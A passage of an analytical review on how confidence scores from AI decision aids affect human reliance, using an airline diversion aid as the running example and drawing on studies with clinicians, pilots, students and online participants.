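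The formula assumes that the operator picks a source to believe. An operator who can tell which of two conflicting answers is right in a particular case can do better than either source, as the students did when they caught three quarters of the errors in the lower band. V therefore measures what the score itself can contribute, and skill in checking advice adds to that.

### Are the same cases hard for both?

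Whether a captain resembles Captain A or Captain B depends on why the aid's confidence is low. If a line of thunderstorms has made the weather at every nearby airport unpredictable, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the captain is likely to face it too. If the aid's training data include few flights to a particular airport, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a captain who has landed there fifty times may have no trouble. A display that distinguished between the two kinds of uncertainty would give crews a better idea of when to take over.

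Much of the evidence suggests that the AI and its operators find the same cases difficult. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* describes doctors looking for abnormal tissue in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. When wrong AI advice persuaded the examiners to change a decision, they tended to be less sure of themselves already, and the AI's assessments of those cases were often unstable. The paper calls this "alignment of uncertainty". A low score would have warned these examiners about the cases in which they most needed help.

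The score may also add little when operators can see for themselves that a case is hard. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave 56 students a ship-steering task with an aid that recommended turns to avoid a collision. Half the students also saw the aid's percentage confidence, which was lower on the harder problems. Both groups followed about three quarters of the recommendations, and they did not differ significantly in safety or trust either. The two groups combined followed 81% of recommendations on easy problems and 64% on hard ones, and the students who saw no percentages evidently also followed fewer on the hard problems.

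The percentages in that experiment were not very informative, though. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's actual accuracy ranged from about 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest. A student who saw "78%" could not tell that advice with that rating was never wrong. A wider scale might have had more effect, so the experiment is weaker evidence against confidence displays than it seems.

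Extra knowledge doesn't automatically change how operators use a confidence score. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy told some of their workers that the model lacked one important fact, marital status, which the workers could see. This didn't significantly change how often they trusted the model or how much its scores helped them. But the model was nearly as accurate without the fact (83% against 84% on test data), so the workers' advantage was small. The researchers suggest that scores may be more useful to experts who have knowledge of their own, but their experiment couldn't test this.

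Designers of a diversion aid could test whether its confidence display can help crews before installing it. They could ask experienced captains to choose airports in the aid's test cases without its help, then compare the captains' accuracy with the aid's in each confidence band. The display can help if the captains are more accurate than the aid in the lower band and less accurate in the upper. If the aid is more accurate in both bands, or less accurate in both, the designers would do better to work on showing crews the reasons behind a recommendation.

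### What clinicians do with scores

Most recent experiments with trained professionals come from medicine. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images without the AI, then ten with its diagnosis, then three more sets of ten with its percentages and, later, marks showing where a tumour might be. The AI was 81% accurate overall.

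Confidence percentages below 90% reduced the clinicians' trust by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, compared with images without one. The clinicians also agreed with the AI less and took longer to make a diagnosis. Percentages of 90% or more had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time. The icing pilots also changed their behaviour in response to low confidence.

Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high scores made the clinicians slightly less accurate, which they attribute to overreliance. This is doubtful. They report a statistically significant drop of 1.5 percentage points for high scores but a non-significant drop of 8.7 points for low scores, which is odd enough to suggest an error in the table. All the clinicians also completed the stages in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results. Images with low scores were probably harder to read,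 which would slow clinicians down whether or not they looked at the score.

A display can also make professionals happier with a system without making their decisions better. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a trial in which nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of five and their review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. They also rated the outlines higher for quality. These ratings and times don't show whether the physicians still caught the bad outlines, so the faster, more trusting review could be either an improvement or a danger.

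Clinicians may be reluctant to change their minds at all. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports how often dermatologists revised a diagnosis after receiving AI advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569, or 86%. They therefore gained 139 correct diagnoses after receiving the advice and lost 82. The mostly lay participants in the datasets of Berger and colleagues, described earlier, accepted correct advice about three times as often.

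If experts seldom change their answers, even an excellent confidence display can improve few of their decisions. It has to lead them to change their answers when they are wrong and the aid is right, and they may feel quite sure of themselves in some of those cases.

### The operator's own certainty

Operators weigh the score on the screen against how sure they already feel. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual reasoning puzzles rated their confidence in a first answer before they saw the AI's answer. Those who gave the lowest rating adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who gave the highest. That difference is far larger than the one Tatasciore's confidence marks produced.

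Relying on the aid when unsure is reasonable if the operator's certainty is a good guide to accuracy. This was true of the two radiologists in *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors*, who classified tumours from MRI scans. Before they saw a machine-learning score, they were right in 30 of the 33 readings they felt sure of, but only 31 of the 51 they considered equivocal. The algorithm was right in 39 of those 51.

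With the algorithm's score, the radiologists felt sure of 35 readings and got 33 right, but they were still right in only 31 of the 49 that remained equivocal. Their total rose from 61 correct readings out of 84 to 64. It would have been 69 if they had kept their own answer when they were sure and taken the algorithm's whenever they were not. The radiologists were unsure about the cases in which they needed help, but they made little use of the algorithm's help in those cases. This is only an illustration, because there were two radiologists and the difference on the equivocal cases could be chance.

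This suggests that captains could choose an airport and note how sure they are of it before looking at the aid's recommendation. The crew could then compare the captain's confidence with the aid's score. A confident captain and a low score would favour the captain's airport, while a hesitant captain and a high score would favour the aid's. If both are low, the crew has reason to look for more information before deciding. This habit needs no new display and would fit before the final decision in FOR-DEC, the decision routine that many airlines teach, but nobody has shown that it would improve diversion decisions.

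### Graded alarms

Engineers faced a similar design question with alarms long before neural networks. A binary alarm shows a value as "ok" or "too high", while a graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, adds an intermediate level such as "potentially too high".

Tatasciore and colleagues summarise divided evidence on graded alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey found in experiments that people performed better with graded alarms than with binary ones. Bartlett and McCarley tested a numerical rating of signal strength, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 and a percentage in a task where people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. None of the three improved how people used the aid.

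Workload may explain the disagreement. In the experiments that favoured graded alarms, participants had a separate task to do at the same time. A grade helps people decide which alarms to check when they can't check them all, which is less of a problem for someone with no other task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest this explanation but say it still needs testing. If it is correct, it would support using displays in cockpits, where the crew always has something else to do, and it might also help explain the good results in the icing simulator.

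People using a graded alarm can do worse than the alarm would on its own, even when the probabilities it gives are accurate. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look for hidden targets in simulated radar images, each visible for one second. An aid then gave a 25%, 50% or 75% chance that a target was present, and these figures matched the true rates.

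With clear images, the students reported a target on 34%, 52% and 77% of trials at the three levels, matching their answers to the odds. False alarms rose from 26% of images without a target at the lowest level to 63% at the highest. Judging from the published averages, the students were right about 70% of the time at both the lowest level (25%) and the highest (75%). They would have been right 75% of the time at both if they had ignored the images and always answered "no target" at the lowest level and "target" at the highest.

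Psychologists call this pattern probability matching, and it is common when people repeatedly choose between uncertain options. The effect of a score also depended on the aid's reputation. The experimenters described one aid as advanced and another as obsolete, although both gave equally accurate advice. When the images were poor and the aid showed 75% confidence, students reported a target on 85% of trials with the "advanced" aid and on 74% with the "obsolete" one.

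### Withholding weak advice

If operators tend to dismiss low-confidence advice, designers could leave it out. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. Online participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them on all or only some of them. The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice and kept the advice equally good in both versions, so any difference came from withholding advice.

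Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when they received it selectively, while other participants tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, because confident people have to keep reconciling the AI's opinion with their own and can rest when it gives none. The self-described experts also accepted less advice as the session went on, but the decline was smaller with the selective AI. Whether captains would react the same way is unknown, because these experts were lay people who rated their own expertise.

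How much operators lose when an aid withholds low-confidence advice depends on how often that advice is right. For the icing aid, withholding it would have removed recommendations that were wrong three times out of four, although some pilots evidently benefited from doing the opposite of what the aid recommended. In the vehicle task, it would have removed 30 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones from every 100 missions. Crews would also have to know that a blank space means low confidence rather than that the aid has failed.

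## What follows when the score is wrong

Suppose a diversion aid shows 95% confidence on recommendations that are right only 82% of the time, like the top band of the invented log. A captain knows that, choosing alone, they are right in 88% of the same cases, so the sensible policy is to follow the aid. The captain expects this to give seven more right decisions in every 100 cases, but it gives six fewer.

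A captain can't tell from a single case that the display is wrong. It shows 95% whether the true success rate is 95% or 82%, and even a correct 95% allows for one failure in twenty. A failure should make the captain suspicious, because it is 3.6 times as likely with the faulty display (18% against 5%). But most outcomes are successes, and each one makes the display seem slightly more accurate again.

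### When a wrong score changes the decision

Underconfidence can do just as much harm. If the aid shows 80% confidence on recommendations that are right 94% of the time, the same captain decides alone and gives up six percentage points of accuracy. This loss is harder to discover than the harm from following bad advice, when the captain lands at the recommended airport and may find out what is wrong with it. A captain who rejects good advice lands somewhere else, usually without trouble, and never learns that the aid's choice was better.

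In both examples the captain's own accuracy lies between the number on the screen and the true rate. For an operator who simply picks the more accurate source, a wrong score does harm only in that range. If s is the confidence shown, a the aid's true accuracy and h the operator's, the loss is

L = |h − a| if h lies between s and a, and 0 otherwise.

If an aid displays 95% confidence but is right 82% of the time, an operator who is right 75% of the time should still follow it, and one who is right 97% of the time would ignore it even if the display were accurate. An operator who is right 94% of the time would follow the aid because of the displayed score and lose 12 percentage points of accuracy. Overconfidence therefore reduces accuracy more for good operators than for mediocre ones, but doesn't affect those who are more accurate than the displayed score.

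A wrong score does less harm when operators check each recommendation. Suppose a display reports that 95% of its advice is right when the true rate is 82%, and an operator has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8, about that of the students in the vehicle-selection task. The formula for the best threshold gives c = −1.64 for the displayed rate and −0.84 for the true one. An operator who uses the displayed rate catches about 4 of the 18 wrong recommendations in every 100, while one who uses the true rate catches about 9. Total accuracy falls only from 88% to 86%, because the operator with the laxer threshold also accepts more good advice. The five extra missed errors could still matter a lot if some of them involve short runways.

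### Puzzles with misleading labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each one, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, which the researchers called calibrated confidence. On seven others the labels were reversed, and on the remaining five they were medium.

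Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 on the miscalibrated ones. The researchers report overreliance and underreliance as odds, which convert to the following percentages.

| | Low label | High label |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 12% | 32% |
| Kept a wrong answer although the AI was right | 86% | 35% |

A wrong low-confidence label did more damage than a wrong high-confidence one. These participants badly needed help, since people working alone in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

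The 18-point difference in accuracy gains measures how strongly people follow confidence labels, not what an airline would gain by calibrating its display. The experiment compared puzzles on which the label pointed towards the right decision with puzzles on which it pointed away, so anyone who obeyed the labels would do better on the first group. Calibration would not eliminate misleading labels, because even a perfectly calibrated system sometimes gives high confidence to a wrong answer. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty may also have contributed, since everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order.

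People followed the labels, even though the high and low ones were right on eight puzzles and wrong on seven, barely better than chance. Participants rated the AI's usefulness at 2.21 out of four on calibrated puzzles and 2.09 on miscalibrated ones. The researchers suggest that people sensed the mismatch. They may have, but the gap in ratings between high and low labels was five times as large (2.48 against 1.87), so perceived usefulness depended mostly on how much confidence the label expressed.

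### Does disclosure solve the problem?

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a milder and more realistic fault. In the first experiment, 126 online participants sorted photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. After ten tasks without feedback, participants judged whether the score was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, then did 30 more tasks.

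The second experiment repeated this with 126 new participants, except that each participant read a statement before the ten initial tasks about which kind of score the AI had. Participants also learned whether each answer was right and, after the tenth task, how accurate the AI had been. They again received no feedback on the final 30 tasks.

| | Underconfident (60%) | Calibrated (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
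|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault, without disclosure | 29% | – | 26% |
| Recognised the fault, with disclosure | 76% | – | 74% |
| Switched to wrong advice, without disclosure | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Switched to wrong advice, with disclosure | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Did not switch to right advice, without disclosure | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Did not switch to right advice, with disclosure | 80% | 73% | 80% |
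| Accuracy gained from the AI, without disclosure | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Accuracy gained from the AI, with disclosure | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

(The rates for not switching to right advice seem to include tasks on which the participant already agreed with the AI, so only the differences between groups mean much.)

Without disclosure, only about a quarter of the participants with a faulty score recognised the fault, and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The fault was hard to detect because participants had seen no correct answers, and over ten tasks a ten-point error amounts to one outcome. Even so, the overconfident score led to more overreliance and the underconfident score to more underreliance, and each removed roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI.

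When a statement disclosed the fault, about three quarters of participants recognised it. Overreliance on the overconfident AI fell from 41% to 32%, but participants also rejected more of its good advice, and the change in their accuracy gain was not significant. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the AI was right as often as before.

The reaction to the underconfident AI is more surprising. Participants' trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4 after the disclosure that such an AI is right more often than its score suggests, which is a reason to follow it more. They apparently treated a flaw in the score as a flaw in the recommendations. Disclosure did not significantly change trust in the calibrated AI, so the distrust probably came from learning that the score was wrong rather than from simply receiving more information.

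This is good evidence against assuming that a warning is enough, but it doesn't rule out better warnings. The statement gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its examples described a 20-point gap when the real one was ten. Knowing only that the aid is overconfident wouldn't help a captain who is right 88% of the time decide whether to follow it. If 95% really means 91%, the captain should still follow the aid, but if it means 82%, the captain should not. A note reading "95% shown, 82% right" would give the captain enough information to decide. But a manufacturer that knows this can display 82% instead, and Li and colleagues themselves regard calibrating the score as the fundamental solution. Disclosure is mainly useful when the manufacturer knows that a score is wrong but not yet by how much.

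Experience can succeed where disclosure failed. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 online participants judge whether an AI was right from its confidence score alone, with the answer after each of 50 trials. Those with an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, and those with an underconfident one from 62% to 88%. The researchers modelled the learning as

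log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)],

where c is the confidence shown and v is the chance of being right that the participant infers from it. The parameter b is baseline trust, and w is sensitivity to the score. Each outcome shifts both in proportion to how surprising it was. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. By these figures, participants read a displayed 60% as about 70% at the start and about 32% at the end. They became more suspicious of the AI and yet made more use of its score, which is what the participants who received a warning failed to do.

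The conditions were very favourable, however. The score separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect user could have been correct 97% of the time, far more often than the bands in the invented log would allow. Even so, when high confidence meant low accuracy, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Li and Steyvers expect delayed or missing feedback to make learning harder, and feedback on diversions is usually delayed or missing.

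Nizri and colleagues propose distorting the score on purpose, and tested this in their rain and loan experiments. They based the adjustment on prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are. Under the weighting they used, a reader takes 92% to mean about 82%, so a display meant to convey 82% should show about 92%. Participants' decisions followed the adjusted scores more closely than plain calibrated ones. For a captain who takes percentages literally, though, a score of 92% still overstates the reliability of advice that is right 82% of the time. The adjustment seems a bad idea wherever training teaches operators to read the number as an error rate.

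### Would the same scores mislead experts?

Experts often have other ways to catch a bad recommendation. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed and interviewed controllers in two UK operations rooms. The controllers compare one tool with another when in doubt, and they know from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases need checking. They are trained never to rely solely on a tool. A participant looking at a photograph of an unfamiliar street has no such checks. An expert who catches an error this way also learns something about the score before the outcome is known.

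A 95% score gives operators a reason to check something else instead, so overconfidence discourages the checks that would expose it. Errors in the top band are also infrequent, even when the score is badly wrong. For example, a captain who sees five recommendations from a band that is right 82% of the time has a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

Evidence from medicine suggests that experience reduces the damage from bad advice but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The ten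 correct suggestions probably had much the same effect as an overconfident score. Wrong AI feedback did less harm in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, but it again affected less experienced readers more, reducing accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

Training may make people more responsive to a misleading statement of confidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a source that had either "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers less often than the public overall, but nearly twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was still in testing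 (8.5% against 4.6%). The public changed their answers about equally often for both sources (11.7% against 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, and outside the experiment it would be. But they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so although the cadets used the label sensibly, the well-tested source was no more accurate than the other. The comparison with a confidence display is loose, because the label described past testing rather than the case at hand, and the cadets were not experts at recognising aircraft. Still, a wrong score can mislead the people who take such information seriously.

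Underconfidence may do more harm than overconfidence when experts already dismiss most advice. The dermatologists described earlier, who adopted the AI's correct answer in only 10% of cases, relied on it less the more medical experience they had. They would be hard to sway with an overconfident score, but an underconfident one would give them another reason to ignore good advice.

A wrong score can also distort operators' view of their own ability. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves tends to move towards the confidence an AI displays, and that this made self-assessment worse for people who were overconfident but less so than the AI. A captain who is right 88% of the time but feels 92% sure could drift towards 95%, and then judge less well when to overrule the aid. This is another reason for captains to note their own certainty before they look at the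 screen.

### Drift after certification

A score can pass every test at certification and become wrong later, even if the aid is unchanged. Suppose that nine in ten of the recommendations marked 95% involve routine weather, where 97% are right, and one in ten involves storms, where 77% are right. Average accuracy is then 95%, which matches the displayed score. If the airline opens routes on which storms affect 40% of these cases, average accuracy falls to 89%. If storms affect 75% of them, it falls to 82%, the same as in the faulty band that made the captain lose six points.

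Traffic can have the same effect. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) warns that when current conditions differ from the training data, predictions of airport capacity can be inaccurate and decisions to hold aircraft on the ground can be unsafe. Users can also cause drift by adapting to a system, as *Beyond P-Values* (2026) notes about clinicians. If several airlines used the same diversion aid, the airport it recommended most often might fill up and stop being the best choice.

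Software updates can also make confidence scores less accurate. Engineers fit a correction such as temperature scaling to one version of a network, and a new version may produce logits with a different spread. If the old temperature stays in place, the displayed percentages can become less accurate even when the update improves the recommendations.

Drift is easy to miss because a score may still rank cases well. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, gives the example of a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used at one where 20% do. If septic patients look the same in both places, and so do the others, the odds behind every prediction should be multiplied by

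(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25.

A displayed risk of 30% should then be 49%. Every percentage is too low, but their order is unchanged, so the AUROC is too. The review also cites a study of seven models for predicting kidney injury, whose ranking ability held steady over nine years while their calibration deteriorated. A manufacturer that monitored only ranking would have missed the deterioration.

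Watching the inputs isn't enough either. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a test of an unmodified model on 152 later patients. Its AUROC was still 0.88, but its probabilities had become too high on average and too extreme. Neither the model's six inputs nor the frequency of thirst had changed significantly. (Extreme probabilities are also a common sign of overfitting, so the fault may have been there from the start.)

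*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared different alarms for AI models in radio networks. An alarm based on changed inputs went off in 43% of periods with one harmless change but only 13% of periods with one severe loss of accuracy. A monitor that estimated the model's errors, averaged over five periods, detected 96% of the degraded cases and raised false alarms in 8% of the harmless ones. EASA's proposed check that inputs stay within the operational design domain is therefore useful, but it can't replace comparing scores with results.

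The right repair depends on what has changed. In tests on an industrial control system, *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) found that recalibration could handle shifted inputs, but retraining was more reliable after the system's configuration changed. For a diversion aid, a stormier season might require only recalibration, while new approach procedures might require retraining. Even after a successful repair, a captain who has learned to read 95% as 82% may keep discounting the number when it is now correct.

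## Why experts accept or reject a confidence display

Pilots who meet a confidence display for the first time have no results to compare it with, so they have to judge it by what the number refers to, what it is based on, whether it agrees with the instruments they already trust, and whether they have time to think about it. Several studies with pilots are relevant to these criteria, but only one displayed a confidence scale for the system's advice. The others tested recommendations, explanations, colours or a different kind of probability, so applying their results to confidence scores takes some judgement.

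### What the number refers to

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a display that showed the chance of landing at a recommended airport, rather than confidence in the recommendation itself. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators, finding diversion airports for six aircraft at a time under time pressure. Each pilot worked through six scenarios with an automated planner from NASA. In two scenarios, the planner only recommended a runway. In two others, it added a probability, such as a 55% chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt, and in the remaining two it also gave reasons for that figure.

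This probability is different from a confidence score. The planner's calculations can show with certainty that a runway with a 55% chance is the best option, because every other runway is worse. The researchers created this situation for half the aircraft, whose best option had a probability between 40% and 65%. The best option for the other half had a probability of at least 80%.

Without the probability display, pilots looked into other airports for 74% of the low-risk aircraft and 73% of the high-risk ones. With it, they did so for 38% and 76%. A high probability therefore saved the pilots a lot of work, but when the probability was low, they still searched for a better option even though, by the planner's calculations, none existed. They also accepted significantly fewer recommendations for the high-risk aircraft than for the low-risk ones.

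Sadler and colleagues suggest that the pilots believed the risk estimate but doubted that the planner had found the best alternative. Some pilots may instead have taken 55% as a sign of weak advice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both lead to the same behaviour. A fuller label, such as "best available runway, 55% chance of landing first time", would at least show how the runway compares with the alternatives and what the 55% measures.

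Pilots ask about such definitions without prompting. In the diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the aid's figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for the technical failure they had just experienced. Only three asked why the aid had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted its criteria. The aid had no confidence score, but a crew that saw one could reasonably ask whether a "right" recommendation means only a safe landing or also a nearby hospital and buses for the passengers.

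### Reasons and sources

Pilots say they want explanations, but there is little evidence that explanations change what they do. In the NASA study, trust ratings were highest when the planner gave its reasons and lowest when it gave only a recommendation. Yet adding reasons to the probability hardly changed how often pilots looked into other airports (38% without reasons and 37% with them for low-risk aircraft, 76% and 78% for high-risk ones). The abstract reports that agreement with the planner rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant.

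In *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, Ternus (2024) tested explanations with 18 professional pilots in an Airbus cockpit simulator at the German Aerospace Center. The advisory system monitors conditions along the route and at the destination and warns of events such as a crosswind above the company's limit. Nine pilots saw only the messages and a summary of each airport. The other nine could also tap a message to see an explanation, the data source and a confidence scale, and open the details behind each airport's rating.

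The extra pages made no significant difference to any overall trust score. On a seven-point index designed for air traffic management, the averages after the first flight were 4.5 with the pages and 4.0 without. This is weak evidence that explanations don't matter, because an experiment with nine pilots in each group would detect a real difference of that size only about one time in six. Several pilots also forgot that they could open the message page. The only significant difference on trust was in whether pilots felt they had enough information to trust the system adequately. After the second flight, those with the pages rated this 3.8 out of five and those without rated it 2.7.

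In interviews, everyone who had the message page valued knowing the source of the data, and seven pilots wanted a link to the original. They were much less sure about the confidence scale. One thought it might help when the system was uncertain but leaned in one direction. Several said they would have to use it for longer to see whether it matched their own judgement and experience.

That was a sensible answer, because the prototype gave them nothing else to judge by. No working AI existed yet. Ternus had written the messages by hand with expert help, and the confidence scale was a fixed image.

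The pilots' preference for sources also makes sense. A weather report has a track record even when the display showing it has none. A pilot can also compare the report with another one in seconds, but has no equally quick way to check a confidence figure of 85%.

### Agreement with familiar instruments

Experts also weigh a new display against older ones. In *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005) studied what crews do when two displays disagree. One display imitated the aircraft's own radar, and the other showed images from NEXRAD, a network of weather radars on the ground. Fifteen two-pilot crews took part in the NASA-funded study, but set-up errors spoiled the data from three, so the researchers analysed 12.

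The crews encountered six possible weather events and saw the displays at 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles from each. Sometimes both displays showed weather and sometimes only one did. Neither display gave a confidence score. The crews rated their own confidence from 0 to 100 and decided whether to change course.

The crews' confidence that the weather was real averaged 92 when both the onboard radar and NEXRAD showed it and 68 when only NEXRAD did. As they flew closer, they became more certain that they should deviate if the onboard radar showed weather, but not if only NEXRAD did. Comments from the crews suggest that they preferred the onboard radar because its sensors are on the aircraft. It was also the system they knew, and Bliss and colleagues think the crews may have suspected that NEXRAD was out of date.

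Two airline captains had worked out the best decision at each point, and the crews matched it in 171 of 288 cases, or 59%. Compared with cases where both displays showed weather, the odds of a correct decision were about four times as high when only NEXRAD did and about half as high when only the onboard radar did. The crews' confidence was a poor guide to when they were right. They felt surest of the display they knew, the onboard radar, and were least confident in their decisions when only NEXRAD showed weather (87, against 90 when only the onboard radar did).

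These odds should be treated with some caution because the 288 decisions came from only 12 crews, and a crew that made a mistake at 160 miles often repeated it at 80. Bliss and colleagues also conclude that confidence in the onboard radar led to some wrong decisions when only NEXRAD showed weather. That can be true even if most decisions in those cases were right, but it gives a different impression from the odds.

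A new confidence display would start in the same position as NEXRAD. If it shows 60% while every familiar instrument looks normal, many crews will probably believe the instruments. Sometimes they will be right to, but a low score is most useful when nothing else in the cockpit indicates a problem.

Agreement can also mislead experts when it comes from shared data. Comparing tools, as UK air traffic controllers do, works best if the tools have independent sources. A score computed from the same weather report the pilot has just read will tend to agree with the pilot's impression, even if the report is wrong.

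### Calibrating trust in an emergency

Some pilots reject the idea of weighing up an aid's advice during an emergency. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups of a diversion aid, with a passenger's heart attack as the example. One mock-up listed the surrounding airports and marked possible problems, such as an approaching storm. The other ranked the airports by criteria the pilot had set. It coloured each entry green if the airport would certainly meet the criterion, red if it certainly wouldn't, and white if the value was right at the limit. Neither mock-up had a numerical confidence score.

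All three pilots said repeatedly that they would need to be able to trust the system. One said that if he had to worry about missing information or miscalculations, he wouldn't use the aid, because "it occupies me more than taking the decision myself". The researchers asked another what he would do if the aid recommended an airport inside a no-fly zone that was missing from its data. He replied that a system with so much influence had to recognise such things. Storath and colleagues conclude that pilots demand guaranteed trustworthiness and refuse to calibrate their trust during an emergency.

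Storath and colleagues present this as work in progress, and three pilots are too few to represent the profession. But the objection is a good one regardless of how many pilots share it. A crew in an emergency has little attention to spare, and a score is one more thing to evaluate. If evaluating the advice takes as long as choosing an airport, the crew is better off without it.

The pilots who demanded a guarantee probably wanted one for the aid's information, not for its choice of airport. They talked about whether the information was complete, recent and valid, and the two airline pilots among them stressed that they never trust anything blindly. A manufacturer can come close to guaranteeing that the aid has processed every NOTAM and recalculates the fuel when consumption changes. No manufacturer can promise that the recommended airport will always be the best one, because that depends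 on forecasts and priorities, so requiring such a promise would rule out every diversion aid. A confidence score might be useful for the choice between airports.

Operators who refuse to calibrate their trust during an emergency could still do it beforehand. The instructor pilots in the icing experiment had very little time, but the confidence graph helped them, probably because many had reduced it to a simple rule. Sadler's pilots were also under time pressure. They checked the weather broadcast or approach charts behind more than 60% of the planner's recommendations when they saw no probability, and between 28% and 44% when they saw one, so the number saved them effort. Whether they were right to check less depends on how accurate the number was, which they could hardly have worked out with six aircraft waiting.

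Diversions are too rare to give pilots much practice with the aid. One pilot in Storath's study recalled four or five in twelve years. He said he would need to use the aid in everyday situations before he would use it in abnormal ones.

Another pilot pointed to legal protection, a reason for acceptance unrelated to accuracy. If a decision ended up in court, he could produce a screenshot to show that he had followed a certified system. A confidence score would strengthen this incentive, because a captain who wrongly overruled advice marked 95% would find the decision harder to defend than one who followed it. Storath and colleagues recognise that such incentives could lead to overreliance.

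### Recommendations and continuous support

The pilots in that feedback study seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints to a ranked list of airports. Zhang and colleagues then tested both kinds of support with 32 pilots, eight for each of four versions of the aid, none of which showed a confidence score. The plainest version had only a table of airports and their data. A second provided continuous support, marking possible problems in yellow and red during normal flight as well as in an emergency. A third recommended up to three airports once an emergency occurred, and used the same colours to show which criteria each airport failed or barely met. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations.

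Each pilot dealt with an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a heart attack on the way from Tenerife to Munich, and a power cut that closed Hamburg airport an hour before landing. In the last case the aid recommended Hanover, a seemingly obvious choice, but it had no traffic data, and other flights to Hamburg would be heading there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. They counted any pilot who chose Hanover without considering the traffic as overreliant.

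| | No AI | Continuous support | Recommendations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI | – | 99 s | 85 s | 119 s |

Overreliance was significantly more common with recommendations alone than with no AI. The other versions did not differ significantly from the plain table, but this doesn't show that they are safe. If continuous support and recommendations alone were equally risky, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed six against four about 30% of the time. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that recommendations alone narrow pilots' thinking, but weak evidence that continuous support narrows it less.

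The aid marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Many pilots considered the wetness harmless but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look towards Hanover.

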